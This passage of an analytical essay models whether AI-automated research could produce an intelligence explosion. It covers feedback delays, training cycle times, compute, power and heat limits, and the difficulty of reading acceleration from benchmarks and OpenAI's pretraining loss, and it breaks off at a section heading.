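Halving the minimum cycle time adds about one doubling by month 48, but it squares the growth factor for every year after that. In practice, the difference between a six-month minimum and a one-week minimum matters far more than the difference between a one-week minimum and none, because growth at the weekly rate would soon reach some other limit.

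Ord expects a fast exponential phase of this kind to end as A nears a ceiling. Forethought's range for how far AI software could improve runs from a millionfold gain to a 10¹⁶-fold gain. In the example with a one-month floor, if growth kept its pace up to the ceiling, the millionfold gain would be complete in month 62 instead of month 48, and the 10¹⁶-fold gain in about month 95.

### A delay inside the equation

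Instead of counting separate cycles, Burtsev puts the delay into a differential equation. Let ξ be a small extra gain in capability, beyond what was expected. Let v be the pace of progress, h the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises, and τ the time an improvement takes to feed back into research. With R as the reproduction number from before,

ξ'(t) = −vhξ(t) + vhRξ(t − τ).

The first term is the drag from harder research. The second is the feedback, which depends on how large the gain was a time τ earlier. Trying a gain that grows as e^(λt) gives

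1 + λ/(vh) = Re^(−λτ).

If the gain is growing, λ is positive and the left-hand side is greater than 1. The right-hand side must then be greater than 1 too, which requires

λ < (ln R)/τ.

However large v is, one trip around the loop multiplies the extra gain by at most R.

Halving the delay doubles the limit on the growth rate, but doubling it through stronger feedback requires squaring R. With a six-month delay and R = 1.2, an extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. With R = 5.3, the peak value in Burtsev's most extreme scenario, it takes at least two and a half months. The six-month delay is an assumption, and Burtsev uses 0.3 years and one year in other scenarios.

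The limit is also weaker than it looks, because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale. Suppose R stays at 2 and an AI company gains one extra doubling of efficiency. Its lead can grow to two doublings after one trip, four after the second and eight after the third. In efficiency itself, the lead grows from 2-fold to 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, which is double exponential growth. A fixed delay therefore rules out finite-time blowup in Burtsev's model, as it does in Ord's theorem, but allows growth much faster than exponential.

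### How long the loops take now

AI research has many feedback loops, and their generation times range from decades to seconds. Ord gives rough figures for three of those in the table.

| What AI improves | Time for one trip | What could set the floor |
|---|---|---|
| The machines that print the finest chips | Decades for a successor technology | Developing and building new machinery |
| Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training | Months | Training steps that must follow one another |
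| Reinforcement learning, the second stage | No reliable public figure | Time to attempt and score tasks |
| Training methods for very small models | Hours to days | Length of a test run |
| Scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions | Seconds | Time to run the model |

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) points out that very long runs are a poor use of money, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first.

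Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, and a company must finish a training run by a fixed deadline. Delaying the start by a time s makes each day of training e^(gs) times as productive but leaves fewer days. The best length for the run is then 1/g, according to *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which criticises this model. Epoch AI puts progress at 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for chips, which makes g about 1.4 per year and the best length 8.6 months. On that trend, training runs would stop getting longer around 2027.

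If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the same formula would give a run of about a month. So companies have a reason to shorten their runs as progress speeds up, and the 3 to 9 months that recent runs have taken is not a fixed minimum.

Training runs of a month already look feasible. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A million chips would need three days if the work could be divided that finely. That may not be possible, because each training step starts from the result of the one before, and extra chips can speed up a single step only so far.

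Reinforcement learning can improve a model without a new pretraining run. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

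This loop may not keep getting shorter. A model has to attempt a task before anyone can score the attempt, so training on work that takes hours or days could make the loop longer. Outsiders have little data on this, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times for both stages of training.

The fastest loops tend to run out of improvements. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed about 41% of the gap to the human record in its first 24 hours but needed 8.7 days to reach 82%. Ord expects scaffolds to hit limits quickly too. An agent can rewrite its scaffold repeatedly, but the model inside stays the same.

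Internal testing also lengthens the cycle, unless the company skips it. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. The company can use the model for its own research before then, once any internal testing is done, so the release date doesn't limit how short the cycle can be.

### Retraining each generation

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude that the months needed for training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, since better algorithms also make training more efficient. If runs take two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can cut its runs to about 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model.

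Efficiency gains of this size do occur. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese system, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic could have stopped there, but it used ten times that amount of compute to train a better model. A company that uses an efficiency gain to make its model more capable cannot use the same gain to finish training sooner.

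Eth and Davidson add that if each run is somewhat faster than the last, runs could eventually approach zero length. But runs can also keep getting shorter without approaching zero. For example, runs that last 1 + 1/n months (2 months, then 1.5, then 1.33) never go below one month. Ord expects training times to reach some limit of this kind.

Davidson estimates the delay in a companion note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His central assumption is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to an exponent p of 1.2. Training must also take half as long for the whole cycle to run twice as fast, which requires a sixth doubling. The exponent falls to about 1.17, still above 1, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

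Retraining has a larger effect on extreme scenarios. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace, accounting for retraining would raise that to two doublings, and p would fall from 2 to 1.5.

Davidson's note also contains a simulation with much longer delays. It starts when AI takes over research, just after a training run of 30 or 100 days, with software improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half the compute then goes to finding better algorithms and half to continual retraining. The table gives the months until the equations blow up.

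| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 1.2 times in the first calculation. The first calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs as progress sped up, while the simulation assumes that runs are still long when AI suddenly takes over the work. The smaller delay is therefore more likely if automation is gradual, and the larger one if it is sudden.

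The simulation reaches infinity because new training raises the AI's ability continuously, with no minimum time per generation. A minimum would prevent this, as in Solomonoff's example. The 20% figure also assumes that a company can halve the length of a training run by halving the computation it uses. Davidson warns that if training cannot be spread over enough chips to do this, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

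### Large gains and overlapping cycles

A minimum cycle time may matter little to people living through the growth, because it doesn't limit the gain per cycle. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model brought more than eight months of progress in two months. The jump shows how much a single generation can add, but it isn't evidence of a feedback loop, because Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research without significant help from AI.

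OpenAI's models have also improved unusually fast this year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the company's record of its models' error in predicting a fixed set of unseen code. On the paper's logarithmic scale, the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This acceleration does not require the generation time to approach zero.

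A company can also work on several future models at once, which shortens the gap between models without shortening the time an improvement takes to feed back into research. The charts that 机器之心 describes include three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. These dates are a month or two apart, but the generation time may be longer, because work on the November model may have started before the September model could contribute to it.

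It can still speed up growth a great deal. Suppose research goes on continuously, but every improvement takes three months to have an effect. With time in years,

A'(t) = kA(t − ¼),

where k measures how much research the company does in parallel. With k = 4, A grows about 10-fold a year, compared with 55-fold if there were no delay. With k = 40, it grows about 1,100-fold a year, compared with 2 × 10¹⁷-fold. The delay makes an enormous difference to the second case, but growth of 1,100-fold a year would still be far outside human experience.

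Even a speed-up without further acceleration could be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress. A long cycle with a huge gain could also be harder to manage than several short cycles with small gains, because society would have fewer systems of intermediate ability to learn from before much more powerful ones arrived.

Policy could impose a minimum time where technology does not. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes it, a company would cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring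 its AI.

A limit on pretraining alone would leave other self-improvement loops unrestricted. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would then have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

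## Chips, electricity and heat: when compute itself grows

AI companies buy more computing power every quarter, so fixed compute is only a simplifying assumption. AI may also eventually design better chips and help build the factories and power stations that chips need. This could relieve the shortage of compute for experiments, and it opens a route to blowup that doesn't depend on software alone. But chips need factories and electricity and give off heat, so physical limits constrain the growth of compute.

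### Two quantities that feed each other

Let a be the level of technology and k the stock of machines. Suppose that more machines speed up research and better technology speeds up the building of machines:

a' = k^m and k' = a^n.

Technology and the number of machines each grow at a rate that depends only on the other, so either one grows linearly if the other is fixed. When both grow, they blow up in finite time if mn is above 1.

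Dividing the first equation by the second gives da/dk = k^m/a^n, or a^n da = k^m dk. Integrating shows that a^(n+1)/(n+1) equals k^(m+1)/(m+1) plus a constant, which becomes negligible once both quantities are large. From then on, k is proportional to a^((n+1)/(m+1)), so

a' is proportional to a^(m(n+1)/(m+1)).

That exponent is above 1 exactly when mn is above 1. If m and n are both 2 and both quantities start at 1, they stay equal, follow x' = x² and blow up at t = 1. Blowup can still happen when one of m and n is below 1, if the other is large enough. For example, with m = ½ and n = 3, the exponent is 4/3.

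Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, applies this condition to an economic model. The economist Charles Jones had published a faulty proof with two co-authors in 2019, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote the new one. In the model, machines do a share α of the tasks in producing goods and a share β of the tasks in research. As in the population model, φ is lower when ideas get harder to find faster. If output is proportional to technology, the economy blows up when

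β > (1 − α)(1 − φ).

If half of each kind of task is automated and φ = ½, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.25, so blowup occurs without full automation. If φ = −1 instead, the right side is 1, and blowup would require automating more than two-thirds of each kind of task. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, and a lower value would make blowup harder.

Machines wear out, but Jones argues that wear in proportion to the stock doesn't change the condition. In the earlier equation x' = x² − x/2, growth died out if x started small enough. That can't happen here, because technology doesn't wear out. However few machines remain, research continues until technology is good enough to replace machines faster than they fail.

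### Three loops with different strengths

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, describes three feedback loops. AI can improve software, design better chips, or produce more chips with the help of robots. The table gives the chance that each loop alone would make progress accelerate once AI has taken over the work.

| Loop | Estimate of r | Probability of acceleration |
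|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1 | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | About 80% |

The estimate for chip technology starts from an r of about 5, which counts all inputs to hardware research. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, r for thinking alone is about 3. Better chips also allow a company to train more capable models, which roughly doubles r. Forethought then lowers r to about 4 because discoveries get harder, and lowers it again, by an unstated amount, because experts think the current way of making chips is approaching fundamental limits. That last adjustment is probably why the probability is only 65% even though r is so far above 1.

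The argument about chip production uses almost no data. If robots can do all the work of building chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots build twice as much. That alone gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarcer raw materials would lower it, but Forethought argues that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. However, the argument starts exactly at the threshold and requires robots that can build a chip factory without people. Even if the 80% is right, it is little help in predicting when such robots will exist.

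The r values of the three loops add, as they did earlier for software and chips, because all three loops enlarge the same pool of AI researchers. If two fields each helped only the other, their r values would multiply, as m and n do. Forethought estimates the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops.

If the separate probabilities were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that software alone or chip technology alone would be enough. The combined figure is lower because the uncertainties overlap. For example, if greater intelligence does little to speed up research, every loop is weaker. The probabilities also leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so Forethought thinks the overall chance is lower.

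Hardware loops take longer to complete than software loops, but stronger feedback can make up for this. Suppose a new generation of chips takes three years to go from design to widespread use. With a reproduction number of 4, Burtsev's limit implies that an extra gain takes at least 18 months to double. The minimum is longer, at 1.9 years, in the earlier example with a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month delay, which might describe software.

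### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI measures computing power in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The table gives its recent growth figures.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Total computing power for 8-bit arithmetic, latest year | 2.6-fold |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold |
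| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with an index of how well chips run AI models and found that the capacity to run agents grew faster than raw computing power. Counting chips, or even arithmetic operations, can therefore understate how quickly the AI workforce could grow.

These rates are high, but growth in new chip capacity has not accelerated. According to Epoch AI, it fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. A strong hardware feedback loop would eventually raise the growth rate. The lack of such a rise so far is weak evidence against a future loop, because people still do much of the work of designing chips and building factories.

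The largest operating AI data centre is Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average electricity use of San Diego. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is next at 946 megawatts. About one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the two is uncertain. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

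Demand does not limit this growth, because demand for tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). Research is adding to this demand. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. The world's capacity to run agents takes more than five months to double, so research could grow at that pace only by taking an increasing share of that capacity.

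### What slows the building of more compute

According to Epoch AI, the tightest limits on making AI chips in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit. Processor dies were not the bottleneck, so the machines that print the finest dies probably weren't either. But only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes those machines, and it sells a few dozen a year. If packaging and memory output grow quickly, these machines could become the next constraint.

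Electricity is available in principle, but connecting to the grid can take years. Companies can avoid the wait by building their own power stations. In *How AI is powered* (2026), the Better Data Center Project counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, enough for 65% of American homes. Developers are building another 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants for the grid, largely because of data centres. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed campuses plan to generate their own power off the grid. Some of these plans will fail, and those that proceed will still need turbines and fuel.

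Even the fastest gigawatt-scale data centers take about a year to build. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Colossus 2 was planned to reach gigawatt scale in 12 months, the fastest of five such projects due this year. Construction of Meta's Hyperion site had begun by December 2024, and the site should reach its planned size in early 2028.

Construction schedules suggest that computing power at the largest sites will grow more slowly. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Continuing that trend would require a site with about 3.9 million H100-equivalents by October 2027, but the largest project Epoch AI was tracking in June reaches only two million by then. A large site takes at least a year to build, so a new project has little time to close the gap. Companies could still keep total compute on trend by building more sites of ordinary size.

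Money also limits the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Unless revenue catches up, any further increase must be paid for with savings, loans or money from investors. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, its spending would exceed the present output of the American economy within five years. Spending growth will therefore have to slow unless AI greatly enlarges the economy, which is the feedback in Jones's model.

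### Heat as waste

Heat speeds up the reaction that produces it in a flame, but a data centre's heat doesn't speed up research, and the operator has to pay to remove it. Epoch AI typically assumes that a whole facility draws 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computing hardware. Most of the extra power is used for cooling.

The electricity needed for cooling is roughly proportional to the power used for computing, so cooling takes about the same share of a large site's electricity as of a small one's. If a site draws 1.4 times the power its computing equipment uses, eliminating the overhead entirely would allow 40% more computing with the same supply. Cooling therefore reduces how much compute a power station can support, but it does not restrict growth more strongly as total compute increases.

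Heat limits how tightly engineers can pack chips. The middle of a thick stack gets hot first, as in a large compost heap. Engineers can pump coolant through the hardware or spread the chips over a larger area. Spreading them out makes signals travel further, but a kilometre of optical fibre adds a delay of only about five millionths of a second, far less than a typical training step for a large model.

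A transistor leaks more current when it is hot, and the leakage heats it further. This feedback loop can destroy a badly cooled chip, so processors slow down or shut off before they get that hot. Heat also affects the pace of construction, because every new megawatt of chips needs equipment to carry away a megawatt of heat.

### How far physics lets compute grow

The Landauer limit is the least energy that erasing one bit of information can take. It equals k_B T ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is the Boltzmann constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is

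1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Epoch AI's June projection puts Colossus 2's computing power at about 1.1 million H100s. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the site's 946 megawatts come to 8.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is 300 million times the Landauer energy, the minimum needed to erase one bit. But a single operation erases many bits inside the chip. If it erases a thousand, the site uses about 300,000 times the minimum.

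Ordinary transistors cannot close that gap. At the Landauer energy, random thermal motion would constantly flip bits. The chance of an accidental flip falls exponentially with the energy that holds a bit in place, and lowering it to one in 10³⁰ takes about 100 times the Landauer energy. Chips also use energy to send signals along wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu took such losses into account in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). They estimated that processors built with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips, could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy.

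The other way to get more compute is to use more power. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites an estimate that 12 million H100-equivalents were about 27% of the AI compute deployed in July, which implies a total of about 44 million. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that total would draw about 40 gigawatts, in line with Epoch AI's description of AI's power use as tens of gigawatts.

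| Source or limit | Power in gigawatts | Multiple of AI's present use |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants planned for data centres | 177 | 4 |
| World electricity generation | About 3,500 | 90 |
| Waste heat of 1 watt per square metre of the Earth | 510,000 | 13,000 |
| Sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 120 million | 3 million |

The waste-heat figure is a rough bound on computing at the Earth's surface. A doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C, so 1 watt per square metre adds about 0.75 °C. The bound applies to fossil, nuclear and fusion power. Solar power can support more computing than this, because much of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, and data centres in space could avoid the bound.

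Using 13,000 times as much power with chips 200 times as efficient would give about 2.6 million times as much compute. Forethought counts a tenfold rise in training compute as a year of recent progress, so this growth in hardware alone would equal a little over six years of progress.

Electricity supply could limit growth in compute within a decade, long before thermodynamics or planetary heat would. Suppose compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year. AI's power use then grows 1.9-fold a year and matches all of today's electricity generation in about seven years, when compute has grown roughly 1,000-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if the trends it reports continue. That is four times the planned capacity of Fairwater.

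### Caps that depend on the exponent

Jafari and colleagues use physical limits to derive conditions under which AI cannot blow up. Let I be capability. Their bound has the form

I' ≤ Φ(I)φ(t).

The function Φ describes how capability feeds back on its own growth. The other factor, φ, is the fastest rate at which hardware can turn information processing into progress. It is the lowest of three caps, set by power, memory speed, and the speed at which data moves in and out. The power cap combines the Landauer limit with the energy needed for cooling.

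If φ is bounded, Osgood's test rules out blowup when Φ grows in proportion to I or more slowly. But if Φ(I) = I², a constant φ gives I' ≤ φI², which permits blowup. According to the paper, feedback from algorithms can be strong enough for blowup "even with frozen resources". Its physical caps therefore cannot settle the dispute about a software intelligence explosion, because they rule out blowup only when Φ grows too slowly for software alone to cause it.

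The power cap is also extremely loose. It rules out finite-time blowup when the theorem applies, but still allows growth far faster than people could manage. Take Φ(I) = I, where the theorem does apply, and suppose capability now doubles once a year. If the chips use 300,000 times the minimum energy, removing that waste would let the same site process 300,000 times as much information. With the same progress per bit, capability could double every 105 seconds without violating the bound.

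The caps on memory and data movement are likely to limit growth earlier, since chips often wait for data and high-bandwidth memory has been in short supply. Jafari and colleagues give no numerical ceiling for either. Each cap also depends on the largest gain in capability that one processed bit can bring, which nobody has measured. Better software could raise that gain for a long time, so calculating a cap requires estimating how far software can improve.

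Another difficulty is that the paper measures capability on a scale with a finite maximum. The scale tracks how close a system's errors on a fixed set of benchmarks come to the lowest errors possible, and a system that reaches those minimum errors gets the highest score. Capability on this scale therefore cannot go to infinity under any growth equation, so excluding blowup rules out nothing that was otherwise possible.

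The paper's economic bound has a similar gap. Under this bound, capital grows at most exponentially in the long run if chip and power prices rise with demand and companies can borrow only in proportion to their capital. But the bound treats the highest possible profit as a function of capital alone, so better technology can't raise it. Extra capital also brings diminishing returns in Jones's model, yet capital can still blow up because better technology keeps raising what the machines produce.

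A physical cap does matter if the explosion depends on growing hardware. In the example with a' = k² and k' = a², suppose power supply limits the stock of machines to ten times its starting value. The stock reaches that cap at t = 0.9, and technology then grows linearly. Technology reaches 500 times its starting value at t = 5.8, compared with t = 0.998 without the cap. If technology's growth also depended on its own level, so that a' = ka², the same cap would not prevent blowup. From a = 10 and k = 10, technology would become infinite after another 0.01 units of time, even with no new machines.

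## What measurements of AI progress can and cannot tell

A limiting term is weakest early in growth, when forecasters most need to measure it. Each curve in the table rises from 1 to 10 in four years. The S-shaped curve is logistic with a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic curve follows x' = kx^1.1.

| Year | S-shaped | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
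| 2 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 5.75 | 5.62 | 5.34 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 55 | 100 | 200 |
| 12 | 93 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Later | Levels off at 100 | Keeps growing | Infinite in year 19.4 |

Up to year 4, the S-shaped curve stays within 3% of the exponential and the hyperbolic curve within 7%. By year 12, the hyperbolic curve is about 160 times as high as the S-shaped one.

Measurement errors make the ceiling even harder to find. Suppose the true path is the exponential and each of the first five readings can be off by 10%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 17, less than twice the latest value, then fits all five readings, and so does one with a ceiling of 17 million. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 8.2, about four years after the last reading, also fits. The 1960 population curve had the same problem, matching centuries of estimates before it failed.

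Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on real data. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and scored each curve on how well it predicted later results. Three of the measures showed clear acceleration. A pair of straight lines described those three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the comparison could not have detected one in the data.

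### Why a rising growth rate is not enough

Even perfect measurements would not settle whether blowup occurs. Osgood's test depends on growth at every size up to infinity, and measurements cover only the sizes that AI has already reached. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a capability measure, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It rises about 1,300-fold in the first year and another 2.4-billion-fold in the second, but it is finite at every date.

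This growth satisfies A' = A√(0.2 ln A), so when A rises by 1%, A' rises by 1 + 1/(2 ln A) per cent. That local exponent is above 1 at every size, so an observer would always find that progress was speeding up further progress. But A never blows up, because the exponent falls towards 1 too quickly. A local exponent below 1 doesn't rule out blowup, since the feedback could strengthen later.

Ord therefore treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests tracking how the exponent changes and how far generation times can fall as well. He adds that measurements of intelligence are too rough to predict what happens when the true exponent is close to 1.

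Burtsev argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. More compute or staff can speed up research while the reproduction number R stays below 1, and a system with R just above 1 can look ordinary for years. Suppose an extra gain in capability would fade by half in about eight months without feedback, and the feedback takes six months to return. Over a year, the extra gain would grow by about 7% if R is 1.1 and shrink by about 7% if R is 0.9, a difference that few measures of AI capability could detect.

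### Scales that create an infinity or hide growth

Some measures reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose an AI system fails on 10% of its tasks, and its failure rate drops by one percentage point a month. After t months it completes an average of x = 100/(10 − t) tasks per failure. This number grows exactly hyperbolically, following x' = x²/100, and reaches infinity in month ten, when the system stops failing.

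METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, has a similar weakness. An AI with an infinite horizon could reliably do tasks of the tested kind at any length, but it might still be poor at creative work or at learning from few examples.

The horizon's growth can also speed up because of the scale it is measured on. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

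Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn exponential growth into a straight line, but it cannot remove a blowup, because a quantity and its logarithm reach infinity at the same time. Most benchmarks, however, have a maximum score, and a scale with a maximum can hide growth of any kind.

FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a benchmark can saturate. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Scores on that tier will now stay flat however fast mathematical ability grows.

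Benchmark scores usually start to flatten well before 100%. In a common statistical model of tests, a system whose ability rises by the same amount each month could score 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. These scores follow an S-shaped curve, which comes entirely from the percentage scale. To avoid this flattening, Epoch AI uses a model of that type to combine benchmarks of different difficulty into one index. The index can keep rising as long as someone writes harder tests, but the size of its units depends on the statistical model, so a straight line on it is weak evidence that underlying progress is steady. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

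### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Measuring prediction error doesn't require anyone to write harder tests. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which is its models' error in predicting unseen code from the company's own software. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

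GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. A change in loss that looks small can therefore accompany a large change in capability, and nobody has a formula for converting one into the other.

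Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found the sevenfold acceleration mentioned earlier by fitting the record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope was small. The loss fell by 0.022 a year, or only about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, which is no more than it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. OpenAI's progress between those two models came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

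The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, and the published losses may not allow for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss about 5% higher, which would hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. Ord suspects an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of unseen code is small.

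More compute could explain much of the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, the gains from two years of ordinary research all appeared in one model around March 2026, and OpenAI then trained larger models with compute it already had. If that is right, the recent drop in loss should be spread over the two lost years as well. The loss then fell by about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier slope instead of seven times, and feedback from AI isn't needed to explain it. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would show how much of the drop came from larger training runs.

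According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Epoch AI's capability index and METR's index both stayed on trend when the loss departed from its own. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer output. A model can get better at predicting each token without improving as much at long chains of reasoning.

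Models can also improve without their loss falling. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

Loss will eventually flatten even if capability keeps improving. Starting from 0.76, a drop of 0.156 a year would bring loss to zero in less than five years. A model with zero loss would have to predict every token of a programmer's code with certainty, which is impossible because programmers make some arbitrary choices. The eventual slowdown in the decline of loss will therefore be poor evidence of a ceiling on intelligence.

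### Anthropic's acceleration and the work Claude leads

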